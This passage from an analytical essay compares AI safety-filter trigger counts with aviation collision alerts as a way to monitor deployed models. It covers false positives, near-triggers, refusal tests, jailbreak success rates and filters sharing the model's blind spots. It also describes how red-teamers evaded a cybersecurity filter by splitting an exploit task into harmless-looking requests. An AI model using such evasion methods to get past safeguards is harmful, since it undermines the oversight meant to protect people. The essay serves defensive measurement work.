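Cunningham and colleagues measured refusals per query, while the 60% reduction in Claude Code is per session. A coding session can contain hundreds of queries. At a rate of 0.05% per query, a session of 200 queries would have about a 10% chance of at least one trigger if triggers were independent. They probably cluster in certain sessions, so the share of sessions with a trigger would be lower. A developer whose customers moved from short chats to long coding sessions could see more triggers per session with no change in the filter or in how people behave.

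The overall trigger rate also depends on the mix of subjects in the traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on Anthropic's earlier filter, gives a false-positive rate of 1.5% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, and 26% on those from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. If one query in 1,000 were as difficult as the GPQA questions and the filter blocked 26% of them, these would add 0.026 percentage points to the overall trigger rate, more than half of the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues measured for the later filter. A filter can therefore have a very low average trigger rate and still be almost unusable for chemists.

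A trigger rate is hard to interpret without a description of the traffic, as results from one benchmark also show. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself on Agents' Last Exam, a test of AI agents. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. If the overall figure is an average over all tasks, the safeguards diverted about 15% of them, roughly 300 times the 0.05% rate in ordinary traffic to Sonnet 4.5. The models and filters also differ, so the ratio doesn't isolate the effect of the tasks.

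Account checks also change the exposure. If a developer bans the users who cause most of the triggers, the count falls because an earlier safeguard has worked. However, if an organisation has not given each user a separate identifier, OpenAI may suspend the whole organisation, which also removes many harmless queries from the denominator.

### Samples, near-triggers and dated changes

Reviewers can't read every conversation, so they need samples of both blocked conversations, to see how many triggers followed a failure by the model, and unblocked ones, to see what the filter missed. For its September system card, Anthropic sampled traffic involving searches for software vulnerabilities, had a language model grade it, and published charts of how often each filter blocked different kinds of request. But the sample came from traffic that Anthropic's probes had picked up, so it can't show how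 much harmful traffic the probes missed.

The two-stage filter also produces a record of near-triggers. At the rates that Cunningham and colleagues measured, the second stage cleared about 109 exchanges for every one it marked for refusal. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that organisations should treat near misses as data about the health of the whole deployment. Most escalations, though, are closer to TAs than to near misses in aviation's sense, because the probe is deliberately sensitive and an escalated question may be harmless. Like TAs, they are useful for spotting changes in traffic but are poor evidence of danger.

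A better near-miss measure would be how much prohibited text the model had written when the filter stopped it. The filter checks the answer in batches as the model writes, so a developer could record whether the filter triggered on the prompt, in the first sentence or after several paragraphs. Late triggers are more serious because part of the answer may already have reached the user.

Developers also need to date every change, as aviation analysts do for new versions of TCAS. Fable 5 had several changes in its first 12 weeks:

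- On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released it with very broad filters.
- On 12 June, Anthropic suspended access after the US government imposed export controls.
- On 1 July, it returned with a new cybersecurity classifier that flagged harmless coding requests more often.
- On 7 August, Anthropic narrowed the biology filter.
- On 1 September, Anthropic released Fable 5.1, which allows users to look for vulnerabilities in source code.

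A monthly chart without these dates would show large changes that had little to do with how often the model failed. The June total would cover only a few days of use. Part of the 60% fall in Claude Code interventions probably comes from the decision to allow more security work, and the rest may come from a more accurate filter.

### Measuring refusals directly

Trigger counts give only indirect evidence about the model's own refusals. A developer can measure refusals directly by switching off the filter and giving the model harmful test requests. Anthropic did this for 16 policy areas in seven languages, using single requests.

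| Harmful requests that got a harmful answer | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Model without product instructions | 3.06% | 5.33% |
| Model in the Claude.ai product | 0.46% | 0.47% |

Without the product's instructions, Fable 5.1's failure rate was about 74% higher than its predecessor's, although Anthropic notes that its grading was deliberately strict. With the instructions, the two models' rates were almost the same. Anthropic expected the cybersecurity filter to intervene far less often with the same release. The tests cover different subjects from the filter, so they don't show that the model got worse at refusing cyberattack requests. But a developer who took fewer interventions as a sign of better refusals would have had no warning of the change in the first row.

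These failure rates apply to test prompts and not to ordinary traffic. OpenAI warns that its own tests use deliberately difficult cases and that their error rates do not represent average production traffic. The number of demands depends on both traffic and behaviour:

demands = harmful requests that reach the model × share that the model answers

The share also varies with the user's skill. In Anthropic's tests of its 2025 system, 86% of jailbreaks (prompts written to defeat safeguards) succeeded against the model without a filter and 4.4% succeeded with one, a risk ratio of about 5% in the terms of the TCAS simulations. A developer that tested its model only with plainly worded requests would greatly underestimate how often it fails against skilled attackers.

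An AI developer can rerun a blocked conversation with the filter off, withholding the answer from the user, whereas aviation analysts can't repeat an encounter without the RA. If the model refuses, the filter was not needed that time. A model can give different answers to the same prompt, so the developer should repeat the run. If the model refuses in eight of ten runs, the trigger could count as 0.2 of a demand.

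### When triggers rise and failures fall

Suppose a developer handles 10 million conversations in each of two months. After the first month, it lowers the filter's threshold so that the filter blocks on weaker evidence. Reviewers examine every trigger in both months and record whether the model had produced prohibited content.

| | First month | Second month |
|---|---|---|
| Triggers | 1,000 | 1,500 |
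| Triggers where the model had produced prohibited content | 300 | 200 |
| Triggers per million conversations | 100 | 150 |
| Confirmed failures per million conversations | 30 | 20 |
| Share of triggers that were confirmed failures | 30% | 13% |

The raw count rises by half, but confirmed failures of the upstream layers fall by a third. A manager who saw only the first row might think the model had become more dangerous.

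If the classifier is otherwise unchanged, lowering its threshold cannot explain the fall in confirmed failures, because it would still catch everything it caught before, and more. The fall must have another cause, such as better refusals, fewer harmful requests or stricter account checks. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because if failures were independent and equally likely in both months, a fall this large would occur less than once in 100,000 pairs of months.

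The developer can measure how the threshold affects the raw count by running the new setting on the first month's stored conversations, as analysts do with versions of TCAS. If the new setting would have triggered 1,700 times that month, the second month's 1,500 triggers represent a 12% fall under the same setting.

The conclusion is less secure if the developer also retrained the classifier. Suppose the old one caught 90% of the model's failures and the new one catches only 40%. The 300 confirmed cases would then represent about 333 failures in the first month, and the 200 would represent 500 in the second. The upstream layers would have let through 50% more failures even though the number of confirmed failures fell. The developer can check for this by testing both classifiers on the same set of known failures.

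A small review sample could also make the comparison between months inconclusive. If reviewers checked only 100 triggers from each month and confirmed 30 in the first and 13 in the second, the estimated totals would be 300 and 195, with 95% ranges of roughly 215 to 385 and 100 to 290. A difference of this size could plausibly be chance, so the developer would need to review several hundred triggers a month.

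### Users who look for gaps

The comparison with aviation is weakest where users try to defeat the filter. Pilots do not normally look for flight paths that TCAS will miss, but some AI users rephrase a request until the filter lets it through. One persistent user can produce hundreds of triggers in a day. If that user then finds a way around the filter, the triggers stop when the harm begins. Developers should therefore count the accounts involved as well as the triggers, and investigate when triggers fall suddenly after a burst of attempts.

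Attackers can also avoid triggering the filter. Trajectory Labs, a company that Anthropic hired to test Fable 5.1, reported 11 possible ways around the cybersecurity filter. In ten of them, the testers split a task into requests that were each harmless or defensive and allowed by Anthropic's policy. Four of these ten sessions produced a working exploit, but only with help from a less capable model. Someone reviewing the conversations one at a time could easily classify every part as permitted use.

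Hiding a filter's triggers can make it harder for attackers to probe, but users whom the filter wrongly affects cannot report the error. Anthropic at first hid one set of Fable 5's safeguards, those for requests about developing advanced language models. The software developer Simon Willison quotes its explanation that users can probe visible safeguards, so these have to be robust, while hidden ones can be narrower and cause few false positives. Anthropic later called the decision a mistake and made the safeguards visible.

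### Shared blind spots

In the "Swiss cheese" model of accidents, each safety layer has holes, and an accident happens when they line up. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) criticises this model for assuming that failures are random. The criticism applies strongly to AI filters. Anthropic built the second stage of its filter from one of its Claude models, and the probe reads the internal activations of the model it guards. If disguising a request works on the guarded model, it may also work on the filter.

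Suppose the model answers 1,000 harmful requests in a month. If the filter misses 5% of them, it triggers 950 times and 50 harmful answers get through. If the filter shares the model's blind spot and misses half, it triggers 500 times and 500 get through. The trigger count falls by almost half even though ten times as many harmful answers get through.

Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence that using different kinds of classifier together can reduce this problem. On a set of jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. Combining the probe with a separate classifier also stopped more attacks than either did alone. But the test used known attacks, so it cannot rule out an undiscovered blind spot.

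### No independent track, and far more events

Radar measures the distance between two aircraft independently of TCAS. An AI developer has a complete transcript instead, which is in some ways a better record, but someone still has to judge whether the answer was harmful. If the judge is another language model, it may make the same mistakes as the filter. Developers can reduce this risk by having human experts grade some of the same conversations without seeing the filter's verdict, and by publishing how often the graders agree. Even then, the transcript usually does not show what the user did with the answer.

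The developer also holds nearly all the evidence. *Beyond Training* stresses that aviation keeps airlines, regulators and accident investigators separate, and warns that without this separation operators tend to suppress reports or regulators tend to politicise them. An outside reviewer could check the developer's classifications on a random sample of conversations, though privacy rules would limit what the reviewer could see.

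Finally, AI systems produce far more events than aviation does. A filter that triggers on 0.05% of queries would trigger 2,500 times in 5 million queries, which is more than the number of RAs recorded in IATA's pool in almost five years. This volume makes changes in the trigger rate easy to detect, but missed cases are still hard to find. If 10 million unblocked conversations contained 100 harmful answers, a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 90% chance of including none of them.

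Reviewers can find more missed cases by concentrating on conversations that the probe escalated but the second stage cleared. If 80 of the 100 missed cases were among 545,000 such conversations, a sample of 10,000 would contain one or two. The other 20 would be in traffic that the probe did not flag. To estimate how many cases the probe misses, the developer would need to insert known examples into the traffic and count how many pass through unflagged, much as airlines test their monitoring software on flights with known RAs.
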